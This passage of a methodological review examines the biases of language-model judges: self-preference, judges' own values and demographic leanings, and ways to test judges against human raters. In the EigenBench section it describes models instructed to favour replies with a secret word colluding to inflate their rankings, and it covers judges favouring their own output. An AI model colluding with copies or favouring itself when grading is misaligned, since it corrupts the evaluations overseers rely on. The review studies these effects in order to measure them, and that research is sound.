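In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for answer quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10 counted as equal in quality. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues took the share of pairs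 in which a judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline from pairs by other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.23. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three showed no clear bias. Seven of the 20 were poor at spotting even clearly better answers. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' by more than that, and three were close to neutral. Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian Judges", though their experiment doesn't test for the scheming the name suggests.

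They write that their baseline removes general preferences for length or style, but the formula doesn't do this. It counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions. If the judge consistently prefers answer X to answer Y, the pair adds one success for X over Y and one failure for Y over X. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs in which the judge is consistent, regardless of which style it prefers. A judge that likes long answers and writes them would still get a high self-preference score.

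The negative scores are also open to question, because models decided which answers were equally good. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. In the remaining fifth, Claude may sometimes have rejected its own answer because the other one was better.

### Why the results differ

All these studies report "self-preference", but each compares the judge's treatment of its own answers with something else, and each can mistake something else for favouritism:

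| Study | Comparison | What can look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The answer key alone | Belief in a mistake, whoever makes it |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The same judge on another model's inferior answer | One inferior answer being more convincing than the other |
| Pombal and colleagues | The same judge on unrelated models' failures | Failures that this judge finds hard to spot |
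| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges on the same answer | Knowledge or taste that the other judges lack |
| Yang and colleagues | The same judge on pairs by other models | A liking for a style that the judge also writes in |

The low figure from Roytburg and colleagues and the high ones from Pombal and colleagues can both be correct. Suppose a judge overlooks 40% of wrong answers to questions it got wrong itself and 10% of wrong answers to questions it got right, whichever model wrote them. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, so it overlooks 40% of them. If another model's wrong answers are split equally between the two kinds of question, the judge overlooks 25% of them. Roytburg and colleagues compare only answers to questions the judge got wrong, so they would find no self-preference. Pombal and colleagues would find a ratio of 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6.

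This judge has no particular preference for its own text, but it still inflates its own model's score because it misses its own mistakes. The stricter comparison is better for explaining the bias, but the broader one is more useful for deciding whether to trust a ranking of models, since the cause of the bias hardly matters there.

Blind spots probably don't fully explain this bias. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 using only criteria that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to overlook the failure when the answer was its own. This result assumes that the five-model vote was right about which answers failed.

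A vote by outside models can't settle such cases, because the models may make the same mistakes or favour the same kinds of answer. Human judgments can provide a more independent standard.

With human scores for every answer, a researcher can calculate:

self-preference = (judge's score − people's score, averaged over its own answers) − (judge's score − people's score, averaged over other models' answers)

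Suppose people and a judge model score how well replies to the clerk respect the wish for independence. The judge gives its own replies 4.2 where people give 3.6, and other models' replies 3.9 where people give 3.7. It scores its own replies 0.6 higher than people do and the others 0.2 higher, so its self-preference is 0.4. Subtracting the 0.2 removes the judge's general leniency but not differences in taste. If the judge writes blunt replies and scores them highly while people dislike them, the difference will still count as self-preference.

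None of these studies had judges score which values a reply expresses. A judge that overrates the quality of its own advice does not necessarily overrate how much that advice favours Security. The risk of overrating is probably greatest for values that sound like praise, such as Benevolence.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing the models' names is the easiest precaution, but it does little by itself, since judges evidently favour their own answers even without seeing names. Ansari and colleagues hid the names in all the rankings in their main experiment. When they repeated 200 questions with the names visible, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

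In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labels can still matter a good deal, using a task that leaves no trace of writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

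Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But other judges also gave high scores to many of those selections, and some judges gave high scores to everything. After correcting for both, the average self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges, and 0.003 points without the two that gave nearly every selection the same scores. A statistical model that allowed the effect to differ between judges found no significant average effect across all ten. It also found large differences between judges, so individual judges may not be neutral even if the average is near zero.

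Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and told it that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another model's.

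The effect was smaller for research proposals and varied with the criterion. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

These results may differ from the small effect of names in the medical study because the judges were given different information. "Your own" directly identifies the judge as the author, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model recognises the name as its own. Ansari's judges also ranked eight answers side by side, so they had more information than a label. The precaution matters most when a system asks a model to review and improve "your answer", as many do.

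### Rubrics, reasoning and panels

Clearer criteria don't reliably reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for an overall ranking of 100 questions, the bias was 1.26 places, about the same as with the criteria. The format of the judgement makes more difference. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers much less when checking criteria than when comparing two answers directly, but about as much as when giving a single answer an overall score.

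Yang and colleagues had judge models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three improved much less on average.

Asking the judge to reason first has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges prefer their own wrong answers less often, and that long reasoning reduced this most. After subtracting their baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned first. Pombal and colleagues found that reasoning did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval.

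Again, some of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Suppose reasoning lowers the share of failures a judge overlooks from 10% to 6% in its own answers and from 10% to 4% in other models' answers. Chen and colleagues would report fewer mistakes in the judge's own favour, but the ratio that Pombal and colleagues use would rise from 1 to 1.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, low reasoning effort raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, while the ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. A researcher who needs correct verdicts should probably still let the judge reason, but can't assume that this makes a comparison between models fair.

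A panel of judges from different families reduces the effect. If one of five judges adds 4.6 points to its own model's score and the others add nothing, the average rises by 0.9 points. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges by majority vote on LiveCodeBench. Compared with each model judging alone, the panel lowered the ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the panel made no significant difference for any member.

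Panels of judges can't remove mistakes that their members share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, where any "pass" is an error. The judges agreed more than chance would predict, so they were often overlooking the same failures.

Researchers can also exclude the subject model's own family from the panel that scores it. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, although this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scores its own output, so any family preference must be for other models in the family. Excluding a model's family means that different panels score different models, and these panels may vary in strictness. Researchers can correct for this by having every judge also score a common set of answers from a family that isn't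 on any panel.

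## How a judge model's own values shape its scores

Judges have to apply some idea of what kind, neutral or fair advice looks like, even if the panel excludes the subject model's whole family so that no judge can favour its own replies or those of a related model. When scoring the advice to the insurance clerk, one judge may treat a blunt warning about money as kind because it protects the clerk, while another treats it as cold. If all the judges share an idea of kindness that most people don't, their scores will agree but still misrepresent what people would call kind.

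### A balanced reply that scored left of centre

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through 20 role-plays on political subjects such as a higher minimum wage or a carbon tax. Three judges (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the replies from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five of which count as left-wing and five as right-wing. The overall score is:

alignment = sum over traits of weight × (trait score − 10)

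Left-wing traits have positive weights and right-wing traits negative ones, so the result runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges agreed closely, with weighted kappas of about .84 to .91. They also scored three control replies:

| Control reply | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |

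The judges could evidently tell left from right, but they did not score the balanced reply at zero. Seven of the eight subject models averaged between 25 and 39, only 9 to 23 points to the left of that reply. Grok averaged −7.8, which did not differ significantly from zero but was 23 points to the right of the balanced reply.

The judges' politics may not be the cause. Khetan and Khetan chose the judges to cover the political range they had seen in early results, with Grok furthest right and GPT furthest left. If each judge's leaning shifted what it scored as neutral, scores for the balanced reply should have varied more between judges than they did.

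The scale itself is a more likely cause. One of its left-wing traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which means weighing competing values, and one of its right-wing traits is "moral certainty". A balanced reply will naturally score high on the first and low on the second. If it gets 18 and 4 on these, and 10 on everything else, its alignment is:

0.875 × (18 − 10) − 1 × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = 13

That accounts for most of the 15.5 points. The same two traits shift the score of any categorical reply to the right, which may be why the right-leaning control ended up further from zero than the left-leaning one. But they explain little of the average lean of the subject models, which scored fairly high on both traits. In the trait-by-trait results, the two traits together account for less than 1 of the models' 17.2 points.

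Since all three judges used the same scale, their agreement could not reveal a fault in it. More generally, a judge's score has three parts:

judge's score = score people would give + lean shared by all the judges + this judge's own error

Judges that agree closely can still share a lean, so ten more judges of this kind would probably just give a more precise estimate of 15.5. Khetan and Khetan found the lean only because they included a reply whose correct score they thought they knew. But "balanced" was their own description of that reply. Ratings from left-wing and right-wing readers would show whether the reply or the scoring was off-centre.

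### Whose ratings a judge reproduces

When there is no obviously neutral text to test with, researchers can check whose ratings a judge's scores resemble. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) did this for 23 open-weight models. It used ratings from 971 people, who had scored tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness, or workplace emails for politeness, on five-point scales. For each text, the researchers used OpinionQA's representativeness score to compare the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the spread of answers in each demographic group.

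With no demographic information in the prompt, the judges' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated raters, and equally close to those of men and women. On average, the models' answers were further from Black raters' answers than from white raters', by .089 for models without instruction training and .047 for those with it. On a five-point scale, a gap of .089 is equivalent to moving about 36% of the model's probability one step further from Black raters' answers, and a gap of .047 to moving about 19%.

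Group size could produce such gaps by itself, because each text had only about six ratings. A judge that splits its probability equally between two neighbouring points can perfectly match four people who are split the same way, but it can't score above .875 against a single rater. Small groups would then seem poorly represented. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore checked their group comparisons with equal numbers of raters, and again using only each group's most common answer.

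Telling instruction-tuned judges whose view to take, an obvious remedy, had little effect on average, but demographic prompts moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. This asymmetry was strongest for offensiveness, where prompts that combined two characteristics increased it. Larger models showed it too. Models without instruction training did not, so that training may be a source.

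One Reddit comment in the data mocks religious politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it, and Llama 70B judged it with and without a profile:

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
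| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The profile raised Llama's score with the men from .76 to .91, but its score with the women only from .64 to .67. Llama apparently answered as if a woman would not mind the comment, but the actual women disagreed with each other. Four people per group is too few to describe men or women in general, but the example shows how a prompt can replace a range of opinions with a stereotype. A judge told to score the clerk's advice "as a reader on a low income" may likewise score it by its own stereotype of what such readers want.

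A reward model's bias can also affect the models it helps to train. *Reward Model Perspectives* compared seven open reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 OpinionQA questions. The reward models broadly agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of .67. Agreement was high for income groups (.91) and low for ethnic groups (.30). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely. Prompting did not reliably steer the models towards a chosen group.

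This is nearly the opposite of the educated profile that Occhipinti and colleagues found, and the difference may partly come from how the study converts rewards into answers. It makes each answer's share proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Two answers with rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get 48% and 52%, but if both rewards are ten times larger, the shares become 27% and 73%, although the order of preference is the same. A reward model whose rewards differ only slightly therefore looks evenly split, which places it closest to whichever groups are most divided, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for survey answers. Comparing only which answer gets the highest reward would avoid this.

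In these studies, the group whose views a judge matches best depends on the model, the task and the measure of closeness. A researcher who uses a judge to score values therefore has to check it on the specific task.

### Different characters, same text

Off-the-shelf judges differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether their values cause the differences in their scores. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared judges trained to have different characters. Scores for identical stories varied with the judge's character, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This was one small experiment, published as a blog post, and it tested stories, not advice. If the pattern holds more widely, much of this effect will remain even when judges don't score text from their own model family.

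Giving a judge model a written standard limits the influence of its own values less than one might expect. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) told Claude 3.5 Haiku to play 20 historical figures and judge replies by the same written description of kindness. The personas' patterns of judgement fell roughly along a line from secular to religious, with the physicist Richard Feynman and Lenin at one end and Pope Francis at the other.

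The same judge can apply a rule differently when it checks other rules at the same time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which contains the rule. When judgments were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient when the rules were checked together. In every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Clearer rules and further training of the judge reduced it, but prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably do so.

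### Checking a judge against the models it judges

Researchers can notice or miss a judge's bias depending on what they compare its scores with. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,440 questions in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, such as one about a mass surveillance plan that sets Security against Self-Direction. GPT-4o wrote the questions from templates and then scored how well each reply fitted a value, from 1 to 6. On average, the models' relative priority for Benevolence was 0.64 points higher on these questions than on the 40-item PVQ, and their priority for Conformity was 0.99 points lower. These results depend on GPT-4o's scores, which the researchers checked in two ways.

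The first check compared GPT-4o's scores on the PVQ with the subject models' self-ratings and found an average correlation of .874. This validation is circular because both sides of the comparison are models. The correlation shows that GPT-4o and the subject models interpret the questionnaire similarly, but not that the self-ratings are accurate or that GPT-4o can score replies to conflicts, which the study found to express different priorities.

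For the second check, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared scores from GPT-4o, another judge model (Qwen3.6-plus) and three data science undergraduates. The correlations between pairs of raters were all between .735 and .804, and GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. This is much better evidence, because it shows that GPT-4o ranks replies roughly as these three students do. The agreement with Qwen adds little, because the two models may share a bias.

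An error that affects only one value also barely lowers the correlation. Suppose GPT-4o matched the students exactly, except that it scored Benevolence 0.6 points too high. If Benevolence accounts for a tenth of the scores and the students' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation would still be .99. If the error occurred only in the conflict replies, it would produce nearly all of the reported shift towards Benevolence. Comparing the students' average score for each value with GPT-4o's, in both settings, would show whether this happened.

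### Claude as the judge of Claude

*Values in the Wild* raises the same issue on a much larger scale, because Claude labelled the values in its own conversations. Huang and colleagues chose this method partly for privacy, so that nobody had to read the conversations. They acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasises helpfulness. The most common label was "helpfulness", in 23.4% of conversations, followed by "professionalism" at 22.9%.

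Six people checked Claude's labels on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers thought of the values they would have named, then checked whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. This is a stricter test than asking whether a label sounds plausible. Claude's labels for its own values passed in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%), and its labels for users' values passed in 93.8%. Its classifications of whether a reply supported or resisted the user's values passed in 90.0%.

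With a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 93%, and Huang and colleagues did not test how much the reviewers agreed with one another. The check also does not settle what should count as a value. In one published example, a user asks for a shorter title for a set of artificial desserts, and Claude's reply is labelled with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Some readers would say a shorter title expresses no value. The reviewers also struggled with such cases, and the researchers kept ordinary helpfulness in the results because it is a large part of what Claude expresses.

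A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), had Claude mark 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored as warmer, and Opus 4.7 as more cautious and rigorous. Anthropic argues that the method measures something real because these results match the impressions of staff and users. This human evidence is informal, and those people already knew which model they were describing.

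The comparison between models is still fairly credible, because a judge that overestimates helpfulness everywhere will raise all three models' scores and leave the differences intact. The comparison between languages is less secure. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, according to its own labels. If the judge mistakes a language's customary polite phrases for warmth, it will report a difference in manners as a difference in values. Native speakers could test this by labelling a sample in each language.

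### Models that vote on one another

Chang and colleagues think a panel made up entirely of models can be useful. What one person calls kind another may call fawning, so there is no answer key for kindness, and collecting human judgements on every model and every system of values would be slow. Their method, EigenBench, lets each model apply its own reading of a written set of criteria, called a constitution, and combines the verdicts:

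1. Two models answer the same question, usually one from a Reddit forum. They don't know the criteria.
2. A judge model, which isn't told who wrote the replies, comments on each in light of the constitution. It then picks the better reply or declares a tie for each criterion. It sees the replies in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.
3. A statistical model converts the verdicts into trust. The trust of judge i in model j is the estimated probability that i would choose j's reply as the best of all.
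4. Each model gets a score that depends on how much the other judges trust it and on how high those judges score themselves:

score of j = sum over judges i of (score of i × trust of i in j)

Every score depends on the others, but only one set of scores satisfies the equation and adds up to 1. A computer finds it by starting with equal scores and repeating the calculation until they stop changing. Google's PageRank used the same idea to rank web pages, with links from important pages counting for more.

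The weighting assumes that a model that behaves more kindly is also a better judge of kindness. Slides on *EigenBench* call this the method's key insight and the result "an unbiased metric". In the paper, however, Chang and colleagues write that the assumption probably holds for kindness but may fail for other traits, since a plain-spoken model isn't necessarily good at recognising plain speech.

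In a test of eight models on kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Llama 4 Maverick last, with about half of Gemini's share of trust. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness in a questionnaire but came sixth in the test. Rankings also depended on the questions. In a group of five models, Grok 4 came fourth on questions from Reddit but second on questions from a collection of chatbot prompts.

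Chang and colleagues' method clearly detected a difference they knew was there. A Llama model trained to be loving scored 1573 on their rating scale, against 1426 for the original, and telling the original to be loving had about the same effect. They also had five models each write a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles. Scores barely depended on which constitution the judges used, and no model scored higher when the judges used the one it had written.

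Another check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key, and the resulting ranking was close to the true one (Kendall's tau of .77, where 1 is a perfect match). This result may not carry over to values. Each science question in the test has one right answer and three wrong ones, so models that know the right answer agree on it, while models that guess tend to choose different answers. A question about kindness has no single right answer, and models with similar training may all favor the same one.

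The human check covered only kindness. Seven people, including some of the paper's authors, each judged replies to about 50 questions. The researchers then measured how differently any two judges divided their trust among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average difference was .3133 between people and .3130 between people and models. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate one another's.

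The human figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, it rises to about .37, so the models were closer to people than people were to each other. Noise could explain this difference. With only about 50 questions per person, each person's estimate is rough, and comparing two people involves two rough estimates, while comparing a model with a person involves only one.

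People's preferences also conflicted so much that they nearly cancelled out, and people declared ties much more often than models did. A judge that rated all eight models equally kind might therefore have come about as close to the human judges. Calculating that judge's distance from them would give a baseline for interpreting the figure of .3130.

A small example shows what the votes can't reveal. Suppose models A and B think kind advice should reassure the clerk, while C thinks it should be frank. They divide their trust as follows:

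| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .45 | .45 | .10 |
| B | .45 | .45 | .10 |
| C | .20 | .20 | .60 |

An unweighted average of the three rows gives C .27. EigenBench gives C .20 and the other two .40 each, because A and B raise each other's scores, which gives their votes more weight. The weighting strengthens the idea of kindness held by most of the judges. If most people preferred C's frankness, the table would not show it.

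Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem by adding up to five copies of a model instructed to use a secret word and to prefer replies containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The ranking of the three models without these instructions changed little, but the copies didn't always follow theirs, and the researchers expect that copies that complied more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority. Models that acquired the same preferences in training can favor one another without a secret word. In a milder test with ordinary models, adding Claude 3.5 Haiku to the group raised Claude 4 Sonnet's rating only from 1530 to 1543, so belonging to the same model family had little effect there.

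Chang and colleagues also describe a version of the method that gives human judgements a fixed share of the weight, regardless of how the models rate one another. Suppose people in the example put .60 of their trust in C and .20 in each of A and B. If their judgements get 30% of the weight, C's score rises from .20 to .38, which moves it from last place to first.

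## Testing a judge model against human raters

A researcher who uses a judge model or a panel of judges to describe advice in human terms needs to know how closely the scores match people's. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research, which found that fewer than 8% of studies using a judge model explicitly tested it against human judgement.

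Running the judge several times is easier than comparing it with human raters, but it tests reliability, not validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only .28 and .34 with the average scores of nine people, and Llama's were 23 points higher on average. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the correlation between two people's scores averaged .97. That is unusually high, perhaps because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and many were plainly bad. Stronger judges may well agree better with people.

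### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a researcher wants a judge to mark which of 10,000 replies to people like the insurance clerk favour Security. A test against human raters has five steps:

1. Fix the definition of Security, the judge model, its prompt and the scale. Try out alternatives on replies that won't be in the test, or the chosen prompt may only happen to suit the test replies.
2. Draw a random sample of the replies that the judge will score, with enough from each subject model to check them separately.
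3. Have at least three people label each reply independently, using the same definition as the judge. They shouldn't see the judge's labels or the names of the models.
4. Calculate how far the people agree with one another.
5. Calculate how far the judge agrees with each person, using the same statistic. Do this for the whole sample, then for each value, subject model and group of raters.

A random sample may contain very few replies that express a rare value. If 6% of all replies express Tradition, a sample of 100 will include about six. The researcher can add replies that the judge marked as Tradition, but must also include enough unmarked replies to find the ones the judge missed. The researcher must then weight the results so that they represent ordinary replies.

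The breakdown in step 5 matters because a judge can treat some models more harshly than others. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a model gave advice adapted to users' own PVQ profiles, and 52 people and GPT-4o rated how logical it was from 1 to 5:

| Version of the model | People | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
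| Adapted by its prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
| Adapted by its prompt and further training | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o and the human raters ranked the three versions in the same order, and GPT-4o's scores were only 0.26 lower overall. But the strongest adaptation lowered logical quality by 0.56 points in GPT-4o's scores and by 0.22 in the human raters' scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o was partly marking down the advice for its values instead of its reasoning.

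### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label in the same way. It can be high when neither rater is any use. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 6 of 100 replies as expressing Tradition:

| | Judge: Tradition | Judge: not Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Person: Tradition | 1 | 5 |
| Person: not Tradition | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90% of the replies, but on only one of the six that the person marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall rates:

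kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both raters would mark "Tradition" on 0.06 × 0.06 of the replies and leave it unmarked on 0.94 × 0.94, so they would agree on 0.887 of the replies. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about .11. A judge that never marked Tradition would agree with the person on 94% of the replies and have a kappa of 0. If the two raters had each marked half of the replies and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be .80.

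With scores such as 1 to 5, a weighted kappa counts a difference of one point as less serious than a difference of three. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with several raters even if some of them skipped items. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not how high they are, so it shows whether two raters agree on which replies express a value more strongly.

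Researchers often call a kappa above .6 "substantial", but whether it is good enough depends on how well people agree with each other on the same items. A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. If two people's scores correlate .36 because each person's ratings are noisy, a judge that captured their shared view perfectly would correlate √.36 = .60 with either of them. A judge that correlates only .36 with each of them is about as noisy as another human rater.

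A judge can also agree with human raters more than they agree with each other when agreement between them is low. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's ratings of logic, GPT-4o's weighted kappa with people was .21, compared with .10 between people. Both figures are low, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o can tell which individual replies are logical.

### The right order at the wrong level

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) describes a worker who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge model scores the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

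They found this problem in practice when they compared 33 judge set-ups, built on seven main models, with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupations. For each pair of responses to the same task, they checked whether the judge preferred the one that workers rated higher, counting ties as half. Every set-up did better than chance, and the typical one agreed with the workers on 63% of pairs. But the share of responses that the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. The workers found 61.1% acceptable.

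A judge's accuracy in ordering pairs of responses was a poor guide to how close its scores were to workers' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.2 points lower than workers did on the nine-point scale, and a judge trained on workers' ratings scored them 1.2 points higher, but both ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. When Lyu and Thompson chose the set-up that was most accurate on pairs, its estimate of the acceptable share was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points on other tasks. Choosing the set-up that estimated that share most accurately reduced the error to 5.8 points and barely affected the ordering.

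Matching people's average score isn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were only 0.12 points too high on average, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses. This can happen when a judge's scores cluster near the threshold. If people score four responses 5, 5, 9 and 9, and a judge gives all of them 7, the averages are equal, but people accept two responses and the judge accepts all four.

Each response had only one human rating, so some of the errors on pairs probably come from noise in the workers' scores. Random noise would not make workers' scores consistently higher or lower than a judge's, so the differences in average score are firmer evidence.

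In research on values, the test of a judge has to match the claim being made. Rank correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is relevant to the claim that one model's advice is more cautious than another's. A researcher who claims that 60% of a model's replies favour Security has to compare the judge's percentage with the human raters'. Comparing values within one model requires the judge's error to be about the same for every value.

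### Removing avoidable errors

Researchers can remove some known sources of error before testing a judge against people's labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff review research that found judges can favour a reply because of its position or length.

Position bias is the easier of the two to deal with. Suppose a judge prefers the cautious reply in 80% of pairs when it comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average, 65%, is the better estimate, and the 30-point difference means that position changes the verdict in at least 30% of pairs. Reporting only one order would overstate or understate the preference by 15 points. If a judge scores a list of replies, the researcher can shuffle the list.

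Length is harder, because a longer reply may really be better. Tiwari's analysis includes the correlation between judge and human scores after removing what reply length can explain:

length-adjusted correlation = (r<sub>JH</sub> − r<sub>JL</sub> × r<sub>HL</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>JL</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>HL</sub>²))

If the judge's scores correlate .5 with people's scores and .7 with length, and people's scores correlate .5 with length, then adjusting for length lowers the correlation between the judge's and people's scores to (.5 − .7 × .5) ÷ √((1 − .7²)(1 − .5²)), or about .24. About half of the apparent agreement disappears. This doesn't prove that the judge rewards only length, because people and the judge may both have scored longer replies higher for covering more of the clerk's situation. Having both compare replies of similar length would help to separate the two explanations.

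A judge may also rely on other surface cues, such as particular words. Lyu and Thompson trained a simple program to predict workers' ratings from the words in each response. It ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best judge. The program was trained on 36,649 ratings and most of the judges were not, so this isn't evidence that the judges only look at words. But a judge of Security adds little if it does no better than a count of words such as "savings" and "safe".

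The design of the judge's task matters too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity, using three levels of detail in the prompt and four rating scales. They converted all the scores to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Across the 240 combinations, the average score was typically only 0.11 points from people's. Some choices had larger effects:

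- Rating scale: Changing the scale alone shifted average toxicity scores by up to 0.93 points. Most of this came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The judges may have read its midpoint as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic".
- Prompt: Detailed instructions and examples improved agreement with people on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha rose from .91 to .94) but made no difference for sentiment.
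- Model: This was the main influence on whether scores were too high or too low. No model was best throughout, and GLM-5.3 ranked anywhere from first to ninth of ten on toxicity, depending on the prompt and scale.

Scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 gave slightly smaller errors than the two seven-point scales. Some of this advantage comes from rounding, because people's average rating for a sentence might be 3.4, and even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would miss such ratings by about 0.25 points on average. The poor results for the scale from −3 to 3 also raise the seven-point group's error, so the finding is not a strong reason to avoid a scale from 1 to 7.

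In a second task, the same models checked 600 answers to difficult questions against the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time. This figure is partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed. All the designs agreed on 429 of the answers, so none could be wrong on those. The direction of the errors is more informative. Accepting wrong answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a detailed one. Two studies could therefore report equally accurate judges and still have opposite biases.

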